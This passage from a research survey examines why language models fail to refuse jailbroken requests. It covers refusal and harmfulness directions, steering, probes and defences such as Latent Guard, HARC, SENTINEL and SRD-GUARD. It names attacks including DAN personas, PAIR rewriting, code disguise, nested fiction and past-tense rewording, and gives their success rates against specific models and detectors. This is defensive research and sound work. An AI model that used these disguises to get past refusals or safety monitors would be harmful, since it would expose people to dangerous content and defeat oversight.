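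### Which findings conflict

The first-token and opening-sentence results support each other. In R1-7B and R1-8B, a small change at the start of the reasoning can alter everything after it. Both sets of results are also compatible with the finding that the reasoning text influences refusal, since the first words affect what follows.

The first-token collapse and the refusal cliff are harder to reconcile, because they come partly from the same two models. In the first-token collapse, the refusal signal drops as soon as the model starts to write, whereas in the refusal cliff it rises during the reasoning and drops when the reasoning ends. Both could be true if the signal dips at the start, recovers as the model describes the harm in its reasoning, and falls again at the end. But one group used vectors from a different model and the other used a probe trained at the closing tokens, so they may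 not have measured the same quantity. Applying both measures to the same replies would settle whether the findings are compatible.

Refusal dilution and the cliff are competing accounts of how attention heads affect refusal. Under dilution, heads that support refusal attend less to the request, so turning their attention back to it should restore refusals. The cliff involves heads that suppress refusal, and removing them should increase refusals even if attention to the request stays low. Shortening the reasoning can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that it will increase refusals. Each might still be right about its own case, since the puzzle attack fills the reasoning with unrelated material and the cliff appears when the model has been reasoning about the request itself.

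Much of this evidence comes from R1-7B and R1-8B, which learned by imitation and have no documented safety training of their own. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that such models may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, refused far more often and reached its decision gradually. Models trained this way may be much less prone to a sudden collapse at the start or end of their reasoning.

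## Internal signals of harm and of refusal

Researchers look for separate internal signals of harm and of refusal so they can tell whether a jailbroken model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway.

### Adding and removing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction by changing the activations of 13 open chat models, a method that researchers call steering. Let $r$ be the direction and $\hat{r}$ the same vector scaled to length 1. To remove the direction from an activation $x$, or to add it, they calculate

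$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + r$$

The dot product measures how far the activation lies along the direction. In a two-dimensional example where $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) lies 3 units along it, and removing the direction leaves (0, 4).

Removing the direction at every layer and position made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. The direction therefore controls refusal, but the experiment does not show whether a model still recognises harm once the direction is removed.

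Pushing a model towards refusal can make it object for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B. Adding any of them raised the refusal rate along a similar curve, though some needed more strength than others to reach their full effect. The researchers also rebuilt directions from prompts that kept the same topics but invited a different kind of refusal. In one example, the model then objected that an AI can't perform actions in the real world.

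### Harm at the request, refusal at the reply

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that the signals of harmfulness and refusal are strongest at different token positions. They had noticed that chat models often stop refusing harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token.

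The prompts contained no jailbreak text. The reference groups were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

| Prompt | Closest group at the last request token | Closest group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
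| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was about to refuse or comply just before the reply. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues applied the same comparison to jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of attack. They concluded that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

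*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) casts doubt on part of this evidence. The original study ran the models without the template tokens to decide which harmful requests counted as "answered" at the request position. Repeating that step on 18 models mostly made the replies incoherent. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the number of harmful requests counted as answered from 39 to 226, but most of the added replies didn't comply. Requests that a model never agreed to answer would be expected to group with the refused ones.

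Zhao, Huang and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the last request token and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 according to the team's conference slides. This is modest evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, because a model may represent the same information differently at different positions. The harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did.

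### The reply-inversion experiment

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction when a model processes a harmless request makes it refuse, so refusal rates can't show whether the two directions have different effects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore designed a question that the model would answer one way if a direction made it judge the request harmful, and the opposite way if the direction only made it inclined to refuse.

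1. They put the request inside a question. The prompt states what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.
2. They ran the model unchanged. It answers "No" for a request to make a cake and "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb.
3. They added the harmfulness direction to the cake prompt, and the answer changed to "Certainly".
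4. They added the refusal direction to the cake prompt instead, and the answer generally stayed "No".
5. They changed the bomb prompt as well. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

The harmfulness direction's effect on the cake prompt is the strongest result. This direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request, but on the cake prompt it makes the model say "Certainly", which would normally introduce a helpful answer. A vector that only promoted the wording of refusals couldn't do both, so the direction must change something that the model uses to judge harm.

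The unchanged "No" with the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because a vector that promoted the word "No" would give the same result even if it also changed the model's judgement. The bomb prompt is more helpful. There, the refusal direction makes the model say, in effect, that a bomb could cause no harm. A vector that promoted negative words regardless of the question would produce that answer, but one that made the request seem more dangerous would not.

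A reader of the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong objected to the term "refusal rate" in this experiment. Elsewhere in the study it meant the share of replies containing phrases such as "Sorry", but here it seemed to mean the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. If the refusal direction mostly produced "No", that might therefore undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

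The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They replied that "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect of promoting words that mean refusal in the context, and that this may be shallower than a true refusal. They expected that without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer like "No".

This exchange doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, but it narrows the finding to a separation between a judgement of harm and a tendency to produce certain words. Whether models also make a more general decision to decline, separate from those words, remains open.

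### A detector based on the harm signal

If a jailbroken model still registers harm, that signal could warn of an attack that the model fails to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a new prompt with the average harmful and the average harmless activation. At each layer $\ell$ it measures the cosine similarity to both averages, $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$, and then takes the mean difference over all layers:

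$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-})\Big]$$

The detector flags the prompt if the result is zero or more. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

These percentages don't account for false alarms, because all the test prompts in that comparison were harmful. A detector could score 100% by flagging everything. Mishra and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On persuasion prompts, Llama Guard 3 beat the published version of Latent Guard in all 15 models they tested, by a median of 0.12. Their prompts weren't limited to successful jailbreaks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each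 other, but Latent Guard's large advantage seems to depend on how the original test measured performance.

### How different attacks affect the signals

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three attacks. They derived the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama model, the two directions were similar around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers. The table shows the results for successful jailbreaks at layer 27, before the model begins its reply.

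| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguise as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Persona framing fits the idea that a model can recognise harm and still answer. Lin and colleagues' account fits the code disguise better, because the model's activations for a disguised prompt look much like those for a harmless one. Each explanation could therefore be right for a different attack.

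The rewriting result is harder to explain. Chua and colleagues list among their main findings that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but in their own measurements PAIR prompts activate that direction and suppress the harm signal. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that attacks suppress the refusal direction, the harm direction, or both, which matches the data.

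The choice of wording matters because, in other experiments, adding a refusal direction makes models refuse. If PAIR prompts already activate this direction, the model should refuse them, yet it answers. The activation may be too weak, or arise too late in the network, to affect the reply. Alternatively, something else that PAIR prompts share with refused requests may activate the direction. Measuring the activation can't show which explanation is right, but strengthening or removing the direction during PAIR attacks would help.

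The low harm signal under PAIR also has two possible explanations. The model may have missed the harm, or PAIR may have made the request less harmful by rewording it, in which case the model may have read it correctly. Comparing the harm signal with human ratings of how harmful each reworded request is would distinguish between these explanations.

Chua and colleagues then looked for the signals while the model was writing its answer. They derived new directions by comparing the first 32 tokens of refusals, harmful answers and harmless answers. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong during the reply, and the activations resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. CodeAttack produced weaker signals that were still distinct from those of harmless answers. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its answer.

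This is limited evidence about the prompt, because by then the harmful text is part of the model's input and the signal could reflect the words already in the answer. The researchers also measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes high values more likely. The result is still useful for defence, since a monitor could stop an answer partway through even if the model did not detect the harm in the prompt.

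### Training the signals to occur together

HARC is short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues based on these findings. For a harmful prompt, it penalises the model whenever either signal falls below a set margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

$p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions. For a harmless prompt, the method penalises the model if either signal is positive. It applies the same rule to activations during the reply. The method aims to make the model refuse at any sign of harm in the prompt or the reply.

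The table compares the original models with versions trained on the same examples by ordinary fine-tuning and by HARC. The attack columns give success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Model and training | PAIR | Persuasion | Nested fiction | CodeAttack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
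| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

HARC reduced average attack success from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well against PAIR, but it made both models refuse many more harmless prompts. HARC's advantage on harmless prompts may not come from coupling, because HARC also includes a penalty that keeps the model's replies to those prompts close to the original ones, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

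CodeAttack remained the most successful attack. The researchers explain that the method can only strengthen an existing signal, and CodeAttack leaves almost none. This supports their view that the code disguise works differently from the other attacks. However, they didn't measure attack success for DAN, even though persona framing is the clearest case of a harm signal without refusal and so the best test of coupling.

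The defence is also easy to undo for anyone who can change the model's weights, since further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke it. The researchers did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

### Roleplay with matched harmless requests

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied persona framing with tighter controls. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format, then put both into the same roleplay text. Across four models, this text reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 41–99% to 10% or less.

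They measured the difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless versions. If $d_0$ is that difference without roleplay and $d_1$ is the difference with it, then the share that remains is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle d_1, d_0 \rangle}{\lVert d_0 \rVert^2}$$

A value near 1 means the roleplay text left the difference intact, and a value near 0 means the difference has almost disappeared along the original direction. The table gives the values for the late layers of three models.

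| Outcome under roleplay | At the request | At the tokens that start the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refuses | not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

Most of the difference between harmful and harmless versions therefore remains at the request but disappears before the reply. The high values at the request are partly expected because the harmful words are still there and the calculation averages over those tokens. The values before the reply are low partly because the model is about to answer both versions. Even when the model still refuses, the difference shrinks by about 70%.

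This pattern is compatible with a diversion. Lin and colleagues say the model fails to recognise intent, while Chowdhury and colleagues say the link between harm and refusal weakens. They could both be right if information about harm is present at the request's tokens but doesn't reach the position where the reply begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments on suffixes also suggest that the failure occurs between the request and the start of the reply.

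The researchers then added the missing difference back to the activations at the start of the reply. This restored refusal, in some settings for every request, but they had calculated the difference from the same requests. Their tests on separate requests are more convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have the same effect.

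These changes don't depend on a classifier's ability to recognise harm, so they are good evidence that the start of the reply controls the outcome. They are weaker evidence that the signal there is specific to harm. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered activations away from the effect of the scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. If the signal were specific to harm, the steering should not have affected most of those requests.

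### Adding an image

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Adding a blank image to harmful text raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% on one test set. Wei and colleagues argue that the models recognise the harm but fail to refuse, whereas earlier researchers had argued that images stop the models from recognising it.

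One study kept the harmful request in plain text and compared activations at the last token. Harmless prompts, refused harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks formed three distinct groups. The largest source of variation separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, and the next largest separated refusals from jailbreaks. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model had detected at least some of the harm.

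The earlier studies mostly moved the harmful content from the text to the image, so they may have tested a different situation. A request to "perform this activity" beside a picture is harder to interpret than a plain request. The keyword search for warnings also has limits, because a model may add a standard warning to any answer about a sensitive topic.

To test the effect of the image, Wei and colleagues calculated the vector from the average refused prompt to the average successful jailbreak. They measured how far the image moved each prompt along this vector, then removed that movement. This made the models safer while keeping their performance on ordinary tasks. The result shows that the movement affects refusal, but the claim that the models had recognised the harm still depends on the grouping and the warnings.

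### What probes may really detect

The main objection to this research is that a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer's activations at each prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same datasets as the training examples but fell sharply on new datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe that scored 99.5% on familiar datasets identified only 29% of harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set, and 42% in AdvBench. One Gemma probe identified none of the HarmBench prompts.

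The activations may still contain useful information despite these low scores. The new harmful datasets contained only harmful prompts, so a probe whose threshold was too high would miss all of them even if it scored most of them higher than harmless prompts. Low accuracy on these datasets could therefore result from either a bad threshold or a bad ranking.

Two further experiments tested what the probes had learned. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only the counts of words and short phrases, without access to a language model. It was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data, so a high score on such data doesn't require any understanding of harm.

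They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified these sentences as harmless. The table shows probe accuracy in per cent on the original harmful prompts, on harmless sentences with the same structure, and on harmless paraphrases with a different structure.

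| Model and dataset | Harmful original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The Llama probe labelled about four in five of the harmless sentences as malicious when they kept the structure of the AdvBench prompts. Once the structure changed, it labelled nearly all of them correctly. Alarming words also caused the probes to misclassify 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

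Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harm. Their results support this for probes trained in the usual way, but don't show that the models fail to represent harm. If the harmful and harmless training prompts differ in structure, a probe can separate them by structure alone, even if the model also represents harm.

### Replies to the objection

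David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make probes work better on unfamiliar data. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input. They then read the model's activation at the end of that instruction. They used 13 datasets and three open models, and always tested the probe on a dataset left out of training.

The instruction raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was nearly the same when the instruction named the classes "A" and "B" (3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma) as when it named them "malicious" and "benign" (3.8 and 3.2). Off-topic text made little difference on Llama. Asking a model to classify therefore seems to make its activations easier to separate, even when the labels are meaningless.

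David and Fomin present this as an answer to the concern about trigger words, because the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. But Wang and colleagues were concerned about trigger words in the users' prompts, which remain. David and Fomin accept that their result doesn't answer the concern about instruction patterns, and they don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

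David and Fomin's figures suggest that Wang and colleagues' probes performed poorly partly because of bad thresholds and narrow training data. When David and Fomin tested how well a direction transferred to a new source of malicious prompts, AUROC was 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen even without the added instruction. On Gemma, the instruction raised it from 0.74 to 0.93. A direction can therefore rank prompts from new data quite well, though surface cues that several datasets share might also carry over.

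Another detector tracks how the harm signal changes from layer to layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports an F1 score of 98.4 on adversarial jailbreaks, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model it tested. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. This is a good practical result, but a detector can work well on a benchmark for the reasons Wang and colleagues describe.

Maruyama and Pace's *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of how harm signals develop during training, addresses the objection more directly. They examined 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting point to the finished chat model, and calculated separate directions for seven categories of harm, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violations.

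On familiar data, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even in the earliest versions of the model. A model with random weights can't recognise harm, so those scores must come from superficial differences between the prompts, which confirms Wang and colleagues' warning.

On the pairs of sentences with the same structure, however, the untrained model scored near chance, and scores generally improved with training. Sentence structure can't explain that improvement, so the model had learned something about the content that distinguishes a bomb from bread. On the paraphrased sentences, early versions of the model scored high again, because the harmless prompts again differed in structure from the harmful ones.

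The seven directions never merged into one. Violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together, while privacy remained furthest from the rest. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary by category. A jailbreak could therefore keep a model from detecting one kind of harm but not another, and an average over many topics would not show this difference.

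When Maruyama and Pace steered the finished chat model towards harmfulness, refusals rose from about 31% of a mixed set of prompts to nearly all of them in some settings. Steering it away from harmfulness reduced refusals only modestly. A harm signal therefore seems to be enough to trigger refusal, but the model can still refuse when that signal is weaker. This is some evidence that the harm and refusal signals are separate, though the reduction could also be small because the subtracted direction captures only part of the model's representation of harm.

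### Testing the separation across models

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the signals at the two positions depend on the request or on whether the model refuses it. They compared 15 open models that often differ in which requests they refuse. A signal that depends only on the request should be similar in every model, whereas a signal of refusal should vary with each model's behaviour.

For each pair of models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They calculated the AUROC with which A's signal ranks the prompts A refused above those it answered, did the same for B, added the two values and subtracted 1. If both models had the same signal and its AUROC was 0.7 for A's refusals, it would be 0.3 for B's, and the result would be 0. If each model's signal had an AUROC of 0.7 for that model's refusals, the result would be 0.4.

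Latent Guard's score gave 0.04 at the last request token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the probability that the model's first word would be a refusal gave 0.45. So at the end of the request the harm signal is mostly independent of the model's decision, but just before the reply the two are closely tied. This supports Zhao, Huang and colleagues' main claim without relying on their doubtful method of labelling replies.

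The harm signal can be independent of refusal and still be a shallow or unreliable judgement. Mishra and colleagues tested it on existing prompts that had new wording, persuasive arguments or jailbreak text around them, and compared it with classifiers that use only the text. The table gives medians over the 15 models, with each detector set to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals. Apart from Llama Guard 3, each detector learned from the same 2,000 examples per class.

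| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last request token | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, last request token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | not applicable | 32.1% |

The linear probe did about as well as a classifier that used a general-purpose summary of the sentence, so the signal at the last request token may contain little information beyond the wording itself. Applying Latent Guard at the last template token raised its catch rate to 44%, but the signal there mostly tracks whether the model will refuse. It catches borderline cases in which the model nearly refused and tends to miss attacks that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

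In one clear exception, with 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe ranked persuasion prompts better than the sentence classifier did in all 15 models, by 0.11. The activations therefore contain some information about disguised harm that this text-only classifier missed. However, persuasion weakened the harm signal in every model when measured with Latent Guard's simpler score. A persuasive argument may therefore partly hide the harm as well as weaken refusal, which is closer to Lin and colleagues' account than the original results suggested.

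### What the objection reaches

The concern about surface cues applies to findings that rely on a signal read from activations, including Zhao, Huang and colleagues' grouping of prompts, Chua and colleagues' measurements of different attacks, the separation of harmless from harmful prompts in vision-language models, and the probe behind the refusal cliff in reasoning models. Some of these studies reduce the problem by keeping the wording similar. Chowdhury and colleagues' matched requests rule out most differences in structure, and Arditi and colleagues compared the effect of a suffix with that of random text of the same length.

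The cues that helped to produce a vector are much less of a problem for the steering results, because adding the vector still changes the model's answer about a cake from "No" to "Certainly". This reply inversion is therefore the best evidence that a judgement of harm and the wording of a refusal are separate inside a model. The vector may still contain a mixture of features, so the experiment can't show which of them the model uses.

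However, steering can't show that a model recognises harm during a jailbreak, because the researcher supplies the signal. That claim still depends mainly on reading activations. A more direct test would use the reply-inversion question with successful jailbreak prompts and check whether subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

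## Asking a model to judge the intent of a request

Researchers can also ask a model whether a disguised request is harmful, then check whether the same model answers it. This doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on commercial models. If a model identifies a request as harmful when asked to judge it but still answers it when prompted normally, the prompt must still contain enough information to reveal the harm.

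### Two copies of the same model

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. One copy of each model received disguised requests as ordinary messages. A second copy acted as a filter and rated the motive behind the same text from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless). Scores of 2 or more, including "uncertain", counted as a pass. GPT-4 then classified the first copy's replies as safe or unsafe.

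The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in several ways. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Disguise | Model answers | Filter passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| Nested fiction | 52% | 3% | 2% |
| Reversed text | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| Background for a novel | 54% | 50% | 35% |
| Past-tense rewording | 57% | 75% | 43% |

GPT-4o answered 89 of the 100 requests disguised as code, but the copy used as a filter passed 3. GPT-4o therefore answered at least 86 requests that the filter had rated as harmful. DeepSeek-V3 answered 87, and its filter copy passed none.

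It is less clear whether the filter detects the harm in a request or only the code disguise. It is told that the text may be a jailbreak attempt, and its explanations often mention the disguise as well as the harm. A filter that blocked anything written as strange code would do just as well on this test. The real filter let through 93% of harmless questions that sound alarming, so it doesn't simply react to alarming words, but those questions were in plain language. Testing it on harmless requests in the same code disguise would show which it detects.

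Past-tense rewording, which turns a request for instructions into a question about how people did something in the past, gets past a model's judgement of intent as well as its refusal. The filter passed fewer than 2% of the original requests but 75% of the reworded ones. In one case, GPT-5's explanation for its top score was that the historical wording suggested an academic interest.

### Do judging and answering fail together?

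If a model answers past-tense requests because it misjudges their intent, it should mostly answer the ones that a copy of it, used as a filter, lets through. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but the overlap expected by chance can be calculated from their published rates. If judging and answering were independent, the share of requests that a model both passes and answers would be the product of the two rates. For GPT-4o, that is 0.61 × 0.87 = 0.53, or 53 requests out of 100. The observed number is 54, close to what independence predicts.

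The next table repeats the calculation for three other models. It also gives the lowest and highest overlap that the two rates allow.

| Model | Answers | Passes | Both, if independent | Both, possible range | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 87 | 53 | 48–61 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 96 | 70 | 69–73 | 71 |
| o4-mini | 62 | 49 | 30 | 11–49 | 33 |
| Qwen3 | 47 | 53 | 25 | 0–47 | 20 |

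With GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-V3 added, independence predicts a total of 284 cases across the seven models, and the observed total is 281.

The match for GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it seems, because its filter passed nearly everything, which forced the overlap to be between 48 and 61. The possible range for Gemini is even narrower. The other two models are more informative. o4-mini answered 67% of the requests its filter passed and 57% of those it blocked. With only 100 requests, chance could change that 10-point gap by almost 20 points in either direction, so the true link between passing the filter and being answered could be absent or fairly strong. Qwen3 answered 38% of the requests its filter passed and 57% of those it blocked. This is the opposite of what would be expected if it answered requests because it misjudged their intent, though chance could just about explain the difference.

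These figures show that a model doesn't simply answer every request it would judge harmless and refuse the rest, but they don't show that judging and refusing are separate processes inside the model. The two copies had different instructions, and any randomness in their outputs would make a real link between judging and refusing look weaker. GPT-4 counted a reply as unsafe if someone could plausibly misuse it, so some of the "answers" may be general history that a careful model would also give.

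A larger data set shows that near-independence isn't universal. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, gave five open models 500 harmful requests that an automated attack had reworded and placed inside ordinary-looking tasks. Each model judged the prompts and answered them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Judged harmful | Safe reply when judged harmful | Safe reply when judged harmless |
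|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 60% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | no cases |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 5 of 6 |

The two Llama models replied more safely to prompts they had judged harmful, and the difference for the 8B model is too large to be chance. The smaller Qwen model did not. All five models gave harmful replies to many prompts they had judged harmful, and Qwen2.5-72B did so for 79% of the whole set. But every prompt in the set was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would score 100% at judging.

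### Ignored intent and absent intent

A model can give a harmful answer because it doesn't act on the intent a prompt reveals, or because the prompt reveals hardly any intent. Diversion can explain the answer only in the first case.

The code disguise leaves the request in the prompt, and the model has to find it to answer it. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a defence called SENTINEL, which compares the reply with the prompt while the model is still writing. The parts of the prompt that match the reply usually contain the real request, so SENTINEL checks whether those parts are harmful. SENTINEL reduced jailbreak success to about 5% or less.

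SENTINEL's success is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the diversion claim, in which the disguise makes the model lose track of the harmful words altogether. A model that writes the harmful instructions must have used the words that ask for them. A weaker version could still be true, in which those words determine the content of the answer but no longer trigger a judgement of harm or a refusal.

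Past-tense rewording is different because a history student could type the same question, and the text alone can't show whether the person asking means harm. Xu and colleagues also asked 95 people whether a model should respond to seven ambiguous requests, and they disagreed on every one. About half favoured answering someone who asked about common gaslighting tactics in order to recognise them, while 66% favoured refusing a question about how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory. When people can't agree on the intent of a request, a model's answer is poor evidence that it was diverted from a harmful one.

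In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions, and had language models and people check that the intent stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B had eight chances to answer each version. It answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

The indirect requests usually still led to harmful answers. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 86% of these, two automated graders considered at least one answer harmful in response to the original request.

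Judgement and refusal weakened together in this experiment. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests but only 15% of the indirect ones. Gemma's internal harm signal also fell as the wording softened. The requests had no added suffix or story to distract the model, so these drops more likely occurred because the softer wording was weaker evidence of harm.

Some of the intent that seems absent from the indirect wording may only be faint, and a classifier can learn to detect it. After training on all three versions, another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, caught 98% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests, reworded in similar ways, to the training data reduced those false alarms, and the final classifier caught 89%.

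### Checking intent before answering

Asking a model about intent as a defence predates these experiments. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes a two-stage method in which the model first identifies the essential intention of a request, then answers using that analysis. The paper attributes the improvement to a weaker tendency to follow jailbreak prompts.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues later tested a version that puts both stages into one prompt. Across seven attacks, it reduced the average success rate from 74% to 49% on Gemma-2-9B, from 67% to 41% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. It did little against the code disguise, which still succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. Those rates come from checking replies for refusal phrases, but GPT-4o also rated the replies to the code prompts as fairly harmful.

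This is surprising, since Xu and colleagues' filters blocked nearly all requests disguised as code. The results may differ because a filter only has to judge the request, whereas a model given the combined prompt also has to respond to the attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that such instructions can override safety prompts. But the two studies used different models and judging instructions, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

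*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) separates judging a prompt from answering it. One model first restates the prompt in five more direct ways, keeping its aim but removing unnecessary story or role play. Four smaller models then score the original and the rewrites for risk. The system blocks prompts with a high score and passes those with consistently low scores. For those in between, it adds a warning, and if the rewrites look riskier than the original, it sends the target model the riskiest rewrite in place of the original.

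The table compares this system with intention analysis on two target models. "Attacks stopped" is the average over three kinds of disguise, and the harmless requests come from a test set of requests designed to sound harmful.

| Defence | Llama: attacks stopped | Llama: harmless refused | DeepSeek: attacks stopped | DeepSeek: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention analysis | 84.6% | 45.7% | 98.7% | 38.3% |
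| SRD-GUARD | 91.4% | 8.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| SRD-GUARD without rewriting | 50.7% | 8.5% | 64.5% | 16.5% |

The Llama model is an "uncensored" version with little refusal training, so its results mostly reflect the defence. Rewriting stopped many more attacks without increasing refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that it exposes intent rather than just making the system more cautious.

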